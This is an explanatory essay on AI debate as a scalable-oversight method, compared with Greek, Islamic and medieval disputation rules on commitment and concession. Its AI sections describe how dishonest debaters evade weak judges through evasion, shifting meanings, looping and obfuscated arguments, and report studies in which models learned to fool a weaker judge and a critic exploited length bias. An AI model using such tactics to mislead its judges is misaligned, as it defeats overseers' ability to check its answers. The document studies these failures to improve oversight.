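# Commitment and Concession Rules in Formal Disputation, and Their Use in AI Debate

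## How does AI debate work, and how do dishonest debaters escape?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers study the method as an answer to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer check.

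Formal disputation is far older than AI debate. Scholars in Greece, the Islamic world, medieval Europe, India and Tibet argued under explicit rules, with one party attacking a thesis and the other defending it. The rules specified what the defender had to admit and when he had lost. AI debate needs similar rules because a debater defending a wrong answer can often evade the other side's questions.

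### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings are only as good as the rater's grasp of the subject. In *Writeup*, an account of 2019 research at the AI company OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and basing their pay on how good their answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers.

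Still, a judge can often check what he could not have produced. Someone who cannot do a backflip can tell whether a robot has done one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed the method, take this a step further. Some answers have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice, but the judge may recognise such a flaw once somebody points to it. The criticism may be faulty too, and then somebody has to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on. Two equally able opponents can supply all of these rounds. The game they propose runs as follows:

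1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win.

The debaters learn by playing this game against copies of themselves, much as programs have learned chess and Go. After training, the user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate, in the hope that training has made it honest.

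AI debate depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration about beaches and weather, and a debater who abandons that line, for instance by proposing Hawaii, loses.

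A short debate can therefore stand in for a very large body of argument. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but he can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end. Because both copies play well, that one game is evidence about all the other games they might have played from there.

### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer only what it can work out for itself (the class P). With one adviser it can also settle questions whose "yes" answers have a proof short enough for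 it to check (the class NP). With two debaters, Alice has to find a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y* from Bob. If *q* is the question and *H* the judge's verdict, she can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Every turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in this class, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

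For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge can test one number but not all of them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob again picks a half, and they continue until the dispute is about one number. The judge only has to test that number and do some addition and subtraction. Alice's only winning strategy is to state the true total at the start.

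The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. The prime-counting game also assumes that Bob knows which half is false, an assumption that later caused serious trouble.

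The 2018 paper has one small experiment. Two debaters argued about which digit an image showed by revealing its pixels one at a time to a weak image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. Unlike a verbal claim, a revealed pixel cannot be vague, and the debater cannot later claim to have meant a different one.

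### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

Language models in 2019 were too weak to argue well, so the OpenAI team used people in every role. Expert debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judges were laypeople in the subject. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team looked for puzzles that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and that had no simple, decisive argument for the right answer.

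Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, not just a statistical edge over some baseline.

In the first format, the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and online crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers hurried, and the team then brought in better judges, who could interact with the debaters. Barnes and colleagues found that the debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges who spent ~an hour". The evidence is informal, since the team worked mostly in-house and looked for failures instead of running large trials, but it suggests that the procedure was at fault as well as the judges. The honest debater can in theory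 always direct the judges' attention to the flawed part of the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater kept moving their attention elsewhere.

### How the dishonest debaters got away

The earliest problem was evasion, in which a dishonest debater avoids giving precise answers and steers the debate away from the weak part of the argument. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied within the iceberg. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges soon lost track of which questions the debaters had answered.

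A dishonest debater can also escape by making an ambiguous statement, waiting to see how it is attacked, and then claiming to have meant whatever is most convenient. Barnes and colleagues liken this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats under pressure to a modest one. In their example, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but it does not follow that any water spills. If it includes the trapped air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to a few hundred characters will be ambiguous too.

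In a misleading implication, a dishonest debater makes only correct claims, but together they suggest a wrong conclusion, often because the debater has broken the problem down in the wrong way. An honest opponent who has to pick one claim to attack won't find a false one.

Looping appeared after the team introduced recursion, in which each new round of debate is about one disputed claim from the last round. If the debater who picks the next claim is chosen at random, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets to pick. The debate may then never reach a claim simple enough for the judge.

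The last weakness is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that some step is probably mistaken. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge has great difficulty telling the two cases apart.

In their December 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano listed remedies for the first four problems. One was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made a statement. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, and they concluded that the PSPACE result had made them too optimistic about debaters with limited computing power. This difference matters for any comparison with older rules, because a rule of conduct can forbid evasion, shifting meanings and looping, but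 it can't directly give a debater the knowledge needed to find a flaw.

### Where the research stands in late 2026

Language models have since become good enough to act as the debaters. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an early success from the AI company Anthropic in 2024, where debaters argued about a science-fiction story the judge had not read. Weaker AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after hearing debaters trained to persuade, compared with 54% without a debate. Results have been less consistent when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge.

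Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran such a test with 507 people and a range of AI judges. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and by design about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even allowing for the different questions, the human judges' 57.6% is far below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate beats a single adviser when the judge is above a certain level of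 capability.

Judging debates is difficult partly because judges respond to style, which makes their overall impression of who argued better a poor guide to who is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Of the debates with such devices, the study included only those that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure does not describe an average debate. It does show that an opponent's presence does not cancel out the devices' effect. Outside the debate format, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*,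 found AI systems more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

The most encouraging training result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. When the judge graded solutions alone, the model learned to fool it. The grades kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked about two points higher and held up through much more training. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's grades alone and training on the true answers.

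The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long text, and it won on almost all problems until the researchers capped the length of its critiques. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plain-language account of the work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that even with the cap, the critic wrote in capital letters about catastrophic and irrefutable flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a critic that lies, since only the solution matters after training, but they count these surface tricks among the method's main drawbacks.

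Theorists have meanwhile returned to obfuscated arguments, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a protocol that handles them when the conclusion does not depend on a few fragile sub-claims. Judges' mistakes remain a concern here too, because Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases a few wrong verdicts during training can lead to many more wrong answers.

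### What a rulebook can regulate

Google DeepMind's word limit was a debate rule that removed one way of exploiting the judge without making the judge less gullible. Competitive debating has many more rules, and *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, proposes borrowing from American policy debate. Older traditions of disputation regulated answers much more closely, but no published trial appears to have tested medieval or Tibetan rules in an AI debate. Comparisons between those traditions and AI debate therefore rest on reasoning rather than direct tests.

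In those traditions, a questioner attacks a thesis with questions or objections, and an answerer defends it. They are the opponent and respondent in Latin texts, and the challenger and defender in Tibetan debate. The mathematics experiments have similar roles, with the solver as answerer and the critic as questioner. In the 2018 game, each debater plays both roles, defending an answer and attacking the opponent.

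A commitment is a statement that a debater has made or granted and that the other side can later hold them to. Debaters can get away with shifting the meaning of their words only when commitments are loose. The rule that Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii is a simple commitment rule, but it binds her only to her line of argument, not to what her words mean.

A debater makes a concession when he accepts a statement or objection from the other side. The rules can let the answerer decide when to concede, or they can state when he must. Letting him decide makes evasion easier, because a debater who never has to say yes or no can put off an awkward question until the judge forgets it.

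Closing a point means settling a disputed statement so that neither side may reopen it in the same debate. Without a rule for closing points, a debater can return to the same question indefinitely, or later quietly deny something both sides had accepted.

The rules the OpenAI team settled on in 2019 contain a little of each. The judge may take a claim as true if both debaters agree on it, and the final round decides the whole debate. A debater facing an objection may either concede the point or challenge it, and doesn't have to concede even if it has no good reply.

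## When did an answerer have to grant a premise he could not refute?

The OpenAI team's final rules did not require a debater to concede an objection, even when it had no good reply. Greek debaters had less freedom. In *Topics*, a fourth-century BC handbook on argument, Aristotle holds that once a questioner has backed a generalisation with several cases, the answerer should either grant it or name an exception. In later debates among Islamic scholars, the default was nearly the opposite. Whoever relied on a disputed premise had to prove it, and a doubter did not have to give a reason.

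### How a Greek debate ran

Book VIII of the *Topics* covers how to conduct a debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Argument and Argumentation*, the answerer first took up a thesis that a person can affirm or deny. The questioner then asked questions and tried to build an argument against the thesis from the answers. The answerer's only task was to avoid refutation until a fixed time ran out.

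An answerer who refused everything could therefore never lose, and neither side would learn anything. In chapter 5, Aristotle says that nobody before him had set out what an answerer should grant in debates for practice or inquiry. In competitions, by contrast, the answerer only had to look unaffected by the attack.

In chapter 4, Aristotle says the questioner's job is to draw the most extravagant consequences out of the thesis, and the answerer's is to show that any absurdity comes from the thesis and not from his own mistakes in defending it. Uckelman (2012), in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*, points out that Walter Burley repeated this almost word for word around 1302 in his account of the obligatio, a medieval disputation about defending a given statement without contradiction. On this view, an answerer can defend a bad thesis well. In chapter 9, Aristotle advises him to prepare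 by attacking the thesis himself.

### Yes, no and "I do not understand"

The questioner has to ask questions that can be answered yes or no. He cannot ask how many meanings "good" has, but he can list the meanings himself and ask whether the answerer agrees. In chapter 7, Aristotle requires the answerer to reply yes or no if the question is clear and simple.

An answerer who does not understand the question may always say so. If he understands it but sees that it has several senses, he gives a plain yes or no when the statement is true in all of them or false in all of them. When it is true in one sense and false in another, he has to say which is which. He should do this straight away, because if he waits, nobody can tell whether he noticed the ambiguity when he answered.

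Aristotle lets an answerer who missed an ambiguity explain later that he had the other sense in mind. This is fair to someone honest but careless, but a dishonest answerer can make the same excuse, and the only check on him is that drawing a distinction late arouses suspicion.

### Which premises deserve a yes

In chapter 5, Aristotle compares each premise with the questioner's intended conclusion, which is always the opposite of the thesis. The answerer should grant a premise if it is more acceptable than that conclusion and refuse it if it is less acceptable, because a good argument moves from what people accept more readily to what they accept less readily. A rule of granting what is true would be little help when the two sides disagree about what is true.

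How much the answerer has to grant depends on how widely people accept his thesis. If he defends the claim that health is worthless, the questioner is trying to prove that health is worth something. Nearly everyone already believes that, so the answerer may refuse any premise that is less obvious. If he defends the popular claim that health is worth having, the questioner is aiming at an unpopular conclusion. The answerer should then grant everything that people generally accept, and also doubtful premises that are less doubtful than the conclusion. When people have no settled opinion about the thesis, he grants whatever seems true and any doubtful premise that is more acceptable than the conclusion.

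An answerer usually decides what to grant by the opinions of people in general. If he is defending a view peculiar to himself, he goes by his own judgement, and if he is speaking for somebody else, he goes by that person's. Aristotle mentions debaters who defend Heraclitus's claim that good and evil are the same. They refuse to admit that one thing cannot have contrary properties at the same time because Heraclitus could not have granted it, though they may well believe it themselves.

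The weakness of this test is that it measures belief, which can be false. In chapter 11, Aristotle accepts this for practice debates because someone may believe a falsehood more firmly than the truth, and a questioner sometimes has to argue from false premises to make progress with him. At the end of chapter 3, he says that an answerer engaged in serious inquiry should refuse a premise unless he is surer of it than of the conclusion, while in an exercise he need only think the premise true.

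In chapter 6, Aristotle tells an answerer who sees that a premise will defeat his thesis to say so as he grants it, so that nobody can accuse him of having missed the danger. If the premise is absurd, he may protest, but he should still admit that the questioner's conclusion would follow from it, which makes it hard for him to dispute the inference later.

### Grant it or give a counterexample

Most arguments need at least one general premise, and this is where a stubborn answerer can do most damage. The procedure in chapter 2 runs as follows:

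1. The questioner puts several particular cases, and the answerer grants those that are true and generally accepted.
2. The questioner asks him to grant the generalisation.
3. If the answerer refuses, the questioner may demand an objection. He may not demand one before he has given cases of his own.
4. If the answerer names a real exception, the questioner removes it and asks for the rest of the generalisation.
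5. If the answerer has no exception to offer, he should grant the generalisation.

The exception must be a case other than the subject in dispute, unless that subject is the only one of its kind, as two is the only even prime number. It must also be an exception to the claim itself, not a play on words. One of Aristotle's examples of such wordplay is the argument that a man can have a foot other than his own, since a cook may well have one.

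This invented exchange illustrates the rule with a generalisation that Aristotle discusses. The answerer's thesis is that deafness is a greater evil than blindness, and he has already granted that sight is a greater good than hearing. To refute the thesis, the questioner still needs the premise that the greater good always has the greater evil as its opposite. To support it, he asks whether freedom is a greater good than comfort, and slavery a greater evil than discomfort. He then asks whether peace is a greater good than a good harvest, and war a greater evil than a poor one. The answerer says yes each time but refuses to grant the generalisation, so the questioner demands an objection.

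The questioner's premise is that the greater good has the greater evil as its opposite. The answerer objects with Aristotle's own counterexample, that vigour is a greater good than health, yet its opposite, weakness, is a lesser evil than disease. The questioner accepts this and restates his premise to exclude cases where one good includes the other, as vigour includes health. The answerer still feels that something is wrong, but he can't think of another exception, so he has to grant the premise. He then loses the argument, because sight does not include hearing and the premise therefore makes blindness a greater evil than deafness.

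The restated premise is still doubtful. Musical genius is arguably a greater good than a sense of smell, but lacking genius is hardly an evil. An answerer who thinks of this after the debate has still lost, because the rule counts only the objections he can produce during it. The translation calls a premise "valid in dialectics" when it holds in several instances and nobody has an objection to it, even though it may be false.

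In chapter 8, Aristotle wavers on whether the answerer could offer a general argument against the premise instead of a counterexample. He first says that a counter-argument is not enough, because some arguments for absurd conclusions are very hard to solve. One is Zeno's argument that nothing can move, yet people rightly go on saying that things move. At the end of the chapter, however, he calls an answerer "ill-tempered" only if he has neither a counterexample nor a counter-argument. On either reading, an answerer who has neither has no right to refuse the premise.

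An ill-tempered answerer faces little more than reproach. Aristotle compares him to a bad business partner who obstructs the common work, and lets the questioner criticise him personally when his refusals have made a good argument impossible. At the end of Book VIII, he adds that it is fair, though not good form, to use any means against someone who will do anything to avoid looking beaten, but his main advice is to choose opponents carefully.

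Questioners can abuse the rule too. In chapter 1, Aristotle recommends that they ask for premises out of order, hide which answer they want and pad the argument with unnecessary material, since "in the multitude of details the whereabouts of the fallacy is obscured." An answerer who has granted each premise may then face a false conclusion without knowing which premise was wrong.

The answerer has to reject the premise that makes the argument go wrong, and explain why it is false. In chapter 10, Aristotle gives the example of an argument that whoever sits is writing, that Socrates is sitting, and that Socrates is therefore writing. Even if Socrates is standing, saying so does not fix the error in the argument, because it would still reach a false conclusion about someone who was sitting but not writing. The answerer has to reject the premise that whoever sits is writing. Any other objection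 only obstructs the questioner, and the worst kind is one that would take longer to answer than the time left for the debate.

### The three Islamic objections

Muslim theologians and jurists had their own traditions of debate. Shams al-Din al-Samarqandi, a logician and jurist who died in the first half of the fourteenth century, turned them into *adab al-bahth* ("the rules of discussion"), a discipline for use in any subject. Belhaj's *Ādāb al-Baḥth wa-al-Munāẓara* (2016) traces its principles to Aristotelian logic and Islamic law. In his foreword to Miller's *Islamic Disputation Theory*, Walter Young credits Miller with showing that al-Samarqandi adapted a method jurists already used. Young also counts more than fifty commentaries and glosses on al-Samarqandi's treatise. Miller considers the underlying theory Aristotelian, but the vocabulary and order of debate Islamic.

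A later short handbook by the Ottoman scholar Taşköprüzade (d. 1561) sets out the system. Arif (2020) translates it in *The Art of Debate in Islam* and cites the historian Khaled El-Rouayheb, who finds that it covers the same ground as al-Samarqandi's treatise without the difficult examples. Miller thought that later authors added little to al-Samarqandi's rules, but *Post-Samarqandi Ottoman Argumentation Theory* questions that judgement, so the handbook may differ from his treatise in some details.

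In these debates the answerer presents an argument for his thesis and the questioner attacks it, whereas in the Greek game the questioner built the argument. Arif quotes an example from another Ottoman scholar, Saçaklızade. The answerer, a philosopher, argues that the world is eternal because it is the effect of an eternal being, and whatever is the effect of an eternal being is eternal. The rules permit three kinds of objection.

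The questioner can refuse a premise and ask for proof (*munaqada*), for example by saying that he does not accept that every effect of an eternal being is eternal. He does not need to give a reason, and the answerer must then prove the premise or find another proof of his thesis. The questioner may not refuse a premise that is evidently true or that he has already conceded. If he does, the answerer only has to point this out.

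If the questioner gives a reason for doubting the premise, such as that an eternal being could choose to create something at a particular moment, the answerer usually gains nothing by refuting that reason. The premise still has no proof, and the questioner might have other grounds for doubt. Refuting the reason helps only when there is no other possible ground for rejecting the premise.

The questioner must not try to prove the premise false before the answerer has argued for it. Taşköprüzade calls this usurpation, because the questioner would be taking over the answerer's job, and warns that it leads to disorder. The rule lets a questioner express a doubt without having to prove anything. It also keeps the answerer from escaping his burden of proof by turning the debate into a test of the questioner's case.

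The questioner can also argue that the proof fails as a whole (*naqd*). Saçaklızade's questioner points out that daily events are also effects of an eternal being, so the same reasoning would make them eternal, which is plainly false. He can instead show that the proof is circular or leads to an infinite regress. The questioner must first give a ground for his objection. If he only says that the proof is faulty, he is guilty of obstinacy and his objection does not count. Once he has given a ground, the answerer must refute it, accept the awkward consequence or find a different proof. If the answerer refutes it, the questioner must give another ground.

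Finally, instead of attacking the proof, the questioner can offer a counter-proof of the opposite conclusion (*mu'arada*). He might argue that the world changes, that whatever changes had a beginning, and that the world therefore had a beginning. The two sides then exchange roles, so the original questioner bears the burden of proof. His opponent may ask him to prove that whatever changes had a beginning, may attack the counter-proof as a whole, or may reply with a counter-proof of his own.

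When an answerer merely reports someone else's view, the questioner can ask him only to show that the report is accurate. Aristotle's defender of Heraclitus may answer as Heraclitus would, but he still has to defend the thesis.

### Does such a debate have to end?

The debate ends when the questioner silences the answerer (*ifham*), who has run out of arguments, or when the answerer forces the questioner to concede (*ilzam*), having met all his objections. Arif explains that Taşköprüzade recognises no third outcome because the burden of proof is on the answerer, who loses if he fails to prove his thesis. This rules out a draw, but it does not show that the debate must end.

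The rules on premises suggest a fuller argument, reconstructed here from the handbook. Each time the questioner asks for proof of a premise, the answerer has to give a new argument, and the questioner may ask for proof of its premises in turn. This can go in only three ways:

- The answerer reaches premises that are evident or that the questioner has conceded. The questioner may not refuse these, so he has nothing left to ask and the answerer wins.
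- The answerer reaches a premise that he cannot prove, and loses.
- The answerer's proofs go round in a circle or never reach a stopping place. Circularity and infinite regress are both recognised faults, so the questioner can attack the whole proof on that ground and win.

This is a good argument about a single proof if both sides agree on which premises are evident, but they may not. A questioner can insist that a premise is not evident to him. The charge of obstinacy covers people who reject what they know to be true, so somebody has to decide whether he knows it, and no rule lets two debaters settle that on their own.

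It also does not limit the number of proofs. The answerer may respond to an objection by proving his thesis in a different way, and an inventive answerer could do this many times. Counter-proofs raise the same difficulty, because each side can answer the other's with a new one, and the two exchange roles each time.

The case of infinite regress is also weaker than it looks, because nobody can present an infinite series of proofs in a debate. The questioner only sees a long series that has not ended yet, and he may be unable to show that it never will. Human debates do end, because people get tired and run out of ideas. Timing them with a clock, as the Greeks did, might end them sooner, but then the answerer can lose because he ran out of time to finish a sound proof.

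### When the doubter cannot name the flaw

In the Greek game, an answerer may be fairly sure that something is wrong with the other side's argument but be unable to say what. If he doubts a generalisation that several cases support, he has to grant it and will probably lose. The rule on acceptability gives him some protection, because it lets him refuse a premise that is less plausible than the conclusion. The two rules conflict when a generalisation has many cases behind it but is still less plausible than the conclusion, and Aristotle does not say which takes priority.

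In the Islamic debate the doubter is the questioner. If he says that the whole proof fails but gives no ground, his objection does not count, and he loses if he has nothing else to say. If he asks for proof of a particular premise, the answerer has to provide it or lose. A questioner who suspects that something is wrong but has no idea which premise is false should therefore ask for proof of each one in turn.

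Aristotle's default rule stops an answerer from blocking a sound argument with doubts he cannot explain, but it also allows false generalisations that nobody present can refute. The Islamic default rule keeps out more false premises, but an answerer can lose with a true thesis because he cannot prove a true claim.

Someone can lose a debate without changing their mind. Aristotle, for example, thought Zeno's argument against motion was hard to solve but still believed in motion. The judge in an AI debate cannot rely on prior beliefs in this way if the verdict is supposed to depend on the debate alone. Under Aristotle's rule, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would have to grant generalisations it doubted but could not refute, while under the Islamic rules it could keep asking for proofs until time ran out.

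## What did a medieval obligatio oblige the answerer to concede?

Aristotle's answerer decides what to grant by judging how plausible it is, and the answerer in an Islamic debate has to prove a disputed premise. Logicians in medieval Europe concentrated on the answerer's duty not to contradict his earlier answers. They practised this by having him defend a statement, usually an obvious falsehood such as "You are in Rome" when he was standing in Oxford.

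An obligatio took its name from the obligation the answerer accepted at the start. The earliest known treatises on it date from the early thirteenth century, and Dutilh Novaes and Uckelman (2016) report in *Obligationes* that most major fourteenth-century authors wrote on the subject. In the most common kind, called positio, the answerer agreed to grant one particular statement, the positum, whenever the questioner put it forward. The rules determined what else he had to grant because of it.

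### How the disputation ran

The questioner could begin by describing an imaginary situation (*casus*) as background. He then stated the positum. The answerer had to refuse it if it could not possibly be true, except in a special variety of obligatio for impossible statements. If he admitted it, the questioner put forward more statements one at a time, and the answerer granted each one, denied it or, less often, said that he doubted it.

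The answerer lost if he contradicted himself. Otherwise the disputation continued until the questioner said *cedat tempus* ("time's up"), and the answers were then assessed. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, the questioner could also use these words to pause the disputation and point out a mistake. The obligation applied only while the disputation was running, so the answerer could stop pretending to be in Rome as soon as the questioner called time.

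Almost all the rules apply to the answerer. The questioner may put forward any proposition, in any order, to try to make the answerer grant a contradiction.

Walter Burley's treatise of about 1302, which became the standard account, lists five kinds of obligatio besides *positio*. The answerer may have to deny a statement throughout (*depositio*), doubt it throughout (*dubitatio*), use a word in a new sense (*institutio*), do something the questioner asks for (*petitio*), or answer as if he knew or doubted something (*sit verum*). *Positio* takes up half the treatise, and most modern research is about it.

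No record of an actual obligatio survives, only rules and worked puzzles. Read (2013), in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, nonetheless thinks that students practised them widely. Reports from the time describe disputations as a way of training students, and the vocabulary of obligationes appears throughout medieval philosophy. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and it doesn't show how well the rules worked when a real student faced a determined questioner.

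### Burley's six rules

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets out Burley's rules for positio as six, which come to this:

1. Grant the positum whenever the questioner puts it forward.
2. Grant whatever follows from the positum.
3. Deny whatever is incompatible with the positum.
4. Answer an irrelevant statement according to the facts. Grant it if you know it is true, deny it if you know it is false, and doubt it if you do not know.
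5. Grant whatever follows from the positum together with what you have already granted and the opposites of what you have correctly denied.
6. Deny whatever is incompatible with the positum and those earlier answers.

In an obligatio, a statement is irrelevant if neither it nor its negation follows from the positum and the earlier answers, whatever its subject. If the positum is "Plato is running", then "Socrates is running" is irrelevant, but "Plato is moving" is relevant because it follows from the positum.

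The rules amount to a procedure for updating a set of commitments, *S*:

1. Start with *S* containing only the positum.
2. Take the next statement, *p*.
3. If *p* follows from *S*, grant it.
4. If not-*p* follows from *S*, deny *p*.
5. If neither follows, grant, deny or doubt *p* according to what you know of the facts.
6. If you granted *p*, add *p* to *S*. If you denied it, add not-*p*. If you doubted it, leave *S* as it is.
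7. Return to step 2 unless the questioner has called time.

In one of Read's examples, the positum is "Every man is running". The questioner first puts forward "You are running". The answerer denies it because it is false and does not follow from the positum, since nothing has established that he is a man. The questioner then puts forward "You are a man". This is true, but the answerer has to deny it because he has already denied that he is running, and a man who is not running would be a counterexample to the positum. He answers according to the facts only when logic leaves the answer open.

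An answerer who follows this procedure correctly can never contradict himself. Suppose *S* is consistent before the next statement, *p*. If *p* follows from *S*, adding it cannot introduce a contradiction, and the same goes for not-*p*. If neither follows, *S* is compatible with both, so he can add either one. *S* therefore stays consistent however long the disputation lasts. Read, who credits the point to Catarina Dutilh Novaes, compares the procedure to a standard proof in modern logic that any consistent set of statements can be extended to a complete, consistent one.

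In principle, then, the answerer always has a winning strategy, but in practice he has to notice everything that follows from a growing set of commitments, and the questioner will pick statements whose connections to them are hard to see. Burley, in *Obligations*, gives the positum "You are running or you are an ass." When the questioner puts forward "You are running", it looks false and irrelevant, so a careless answerer denies it and then has to grant that he is an ass. Burley's solution is that "You are running" is relevant because nobody can be both a man and an ass. The positum can therefore be true only if the answerer is running, so he should have granted that he is.

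The questioner can cause trouble by making the rules themselves the subject of the disputation. In another of Burley's puzzles, the positum is "Nothing is posited to you". The questioner puts forward "Everything that follows from the positum must be granted", and the answerer grants it because it sounds like one of the rules. But this statement implies that something follows from the positum, and therefore that there is a positum, which contradicts the one he accepted. Burley replies that the answerer should have denied the statement. The actual rule is only that if something follows from the positum, the answerer must grant it.

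What the answerer must concede also depends on what it means for one statement to follow from another, so two people can accept Burley's rules and still disagree about a concession. *Obligations and Conditionals* (2015) distinguishes four kinds of inference in the medieval discussions, from strict logical validity to conditionals that merely seem true. When the positum is impossible, Burley bars the principle that anything follows from an impossibility, because under it the answerer would have to grant and deny everything. He allows only inferences so obvious that nobody could believe the opposite.

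### What happens to doubtful statements

Uckelman points out that an answerer who doubted everything after the positum would stay consistent but break the rules. He may doubt a statement only if it is irrelevant and he does not know whether it is true. This is stricter than the Islamic rule, under which a questioner can doubt a premise without giving a reason. The medieval rule still depends on what the answerer knows, which another person cannot always check. Medieval authors avoided this difficulty by using examples whose truth nobody present could know, such as the statement that the king is sitting down.

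Doubting is the only reply that leaves *S* unchanged, so the answerer may later have to give a different reply to the same statement. Suppose the positum is "The king is sitting or you are running". The exchange then goes as follows:

- "The king is sitting." The answerer doubts it.
- "You are running." He denies it, because it is irrelevant and false.
- "The king is sitting." He now has to grant it, because it follows from the positum and his denial.

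Burley accepts this result, even though the answerer has learned nothing about the king in the meantime. A doubt may later become a grant or a denial, but a grant can never become a denial, nor a denial a grant, so either answer settles the point for the rest of the disputation.

The answerer cannot withdraw a concession even if the facts change. If he truthfully grants "You are sitting" and then stands up, he must keep granting it because, according to Burley, all the answers must describe the same instant.

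### How to prove that someone is a bishop

Later logicians found one consequence of Burley's rules much harder to accept. In one example, an answerer who is neither in Rome nor a bishop accepts the positum "You are in Rome".

The questioner puts forward "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." This does not follow from the positum, since the answerer could be in Rome without being a bishop. It is also compatible with the positum, since he could be a bishop in Rome. It is therefore irrelevant, and he has to answer according to the facts. He is not actually in Rome, which makes the statement true, so he grants it.

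The questioner then puts forward "You are a bishop." The answerer is committed to the claims that he is in Rome and that he is either not in Rome or a bishop. These imply that he is a bishop, so he has to grant it.

The bishop example generalizes. Let *p* be any positum the answerer knows to be false, and *q* any statement that could be true along with *p*. The questioner first puts forward "not-*p* or *q*".

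- If *p* implies *q*, then "not-*p* or *q*" follows from the positum, and the answerer has to grant it.
- If *p* does not imply *q*, then "not-*p* or *q*" is irrelevant. It is also true, because *p* is false, so he has to grant it for that reason.

Either way, the answerer is now committed to *p* and to "not-*p* or *q*", which together entail *q*. In Burley's words, "one can prove any false proposition that is compossible with it", where "compossible" means able to be true together. The proposition must be compossible with *p* because, if *q* were incompatible with *p*, "not-*p* or *q*" would be too, and the answerer would deny it.

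The questioner can commit the answerer to being a bishop or to not being one by changing only the order of the statements. If the questioner starts with "You are a bishop", the answerer denies it because it is irrelevant and false. He then has to deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because he is committed to being in Rome and to not being a bishop. Burley's only remedy is to advise the answerer to pay special attention to the order.

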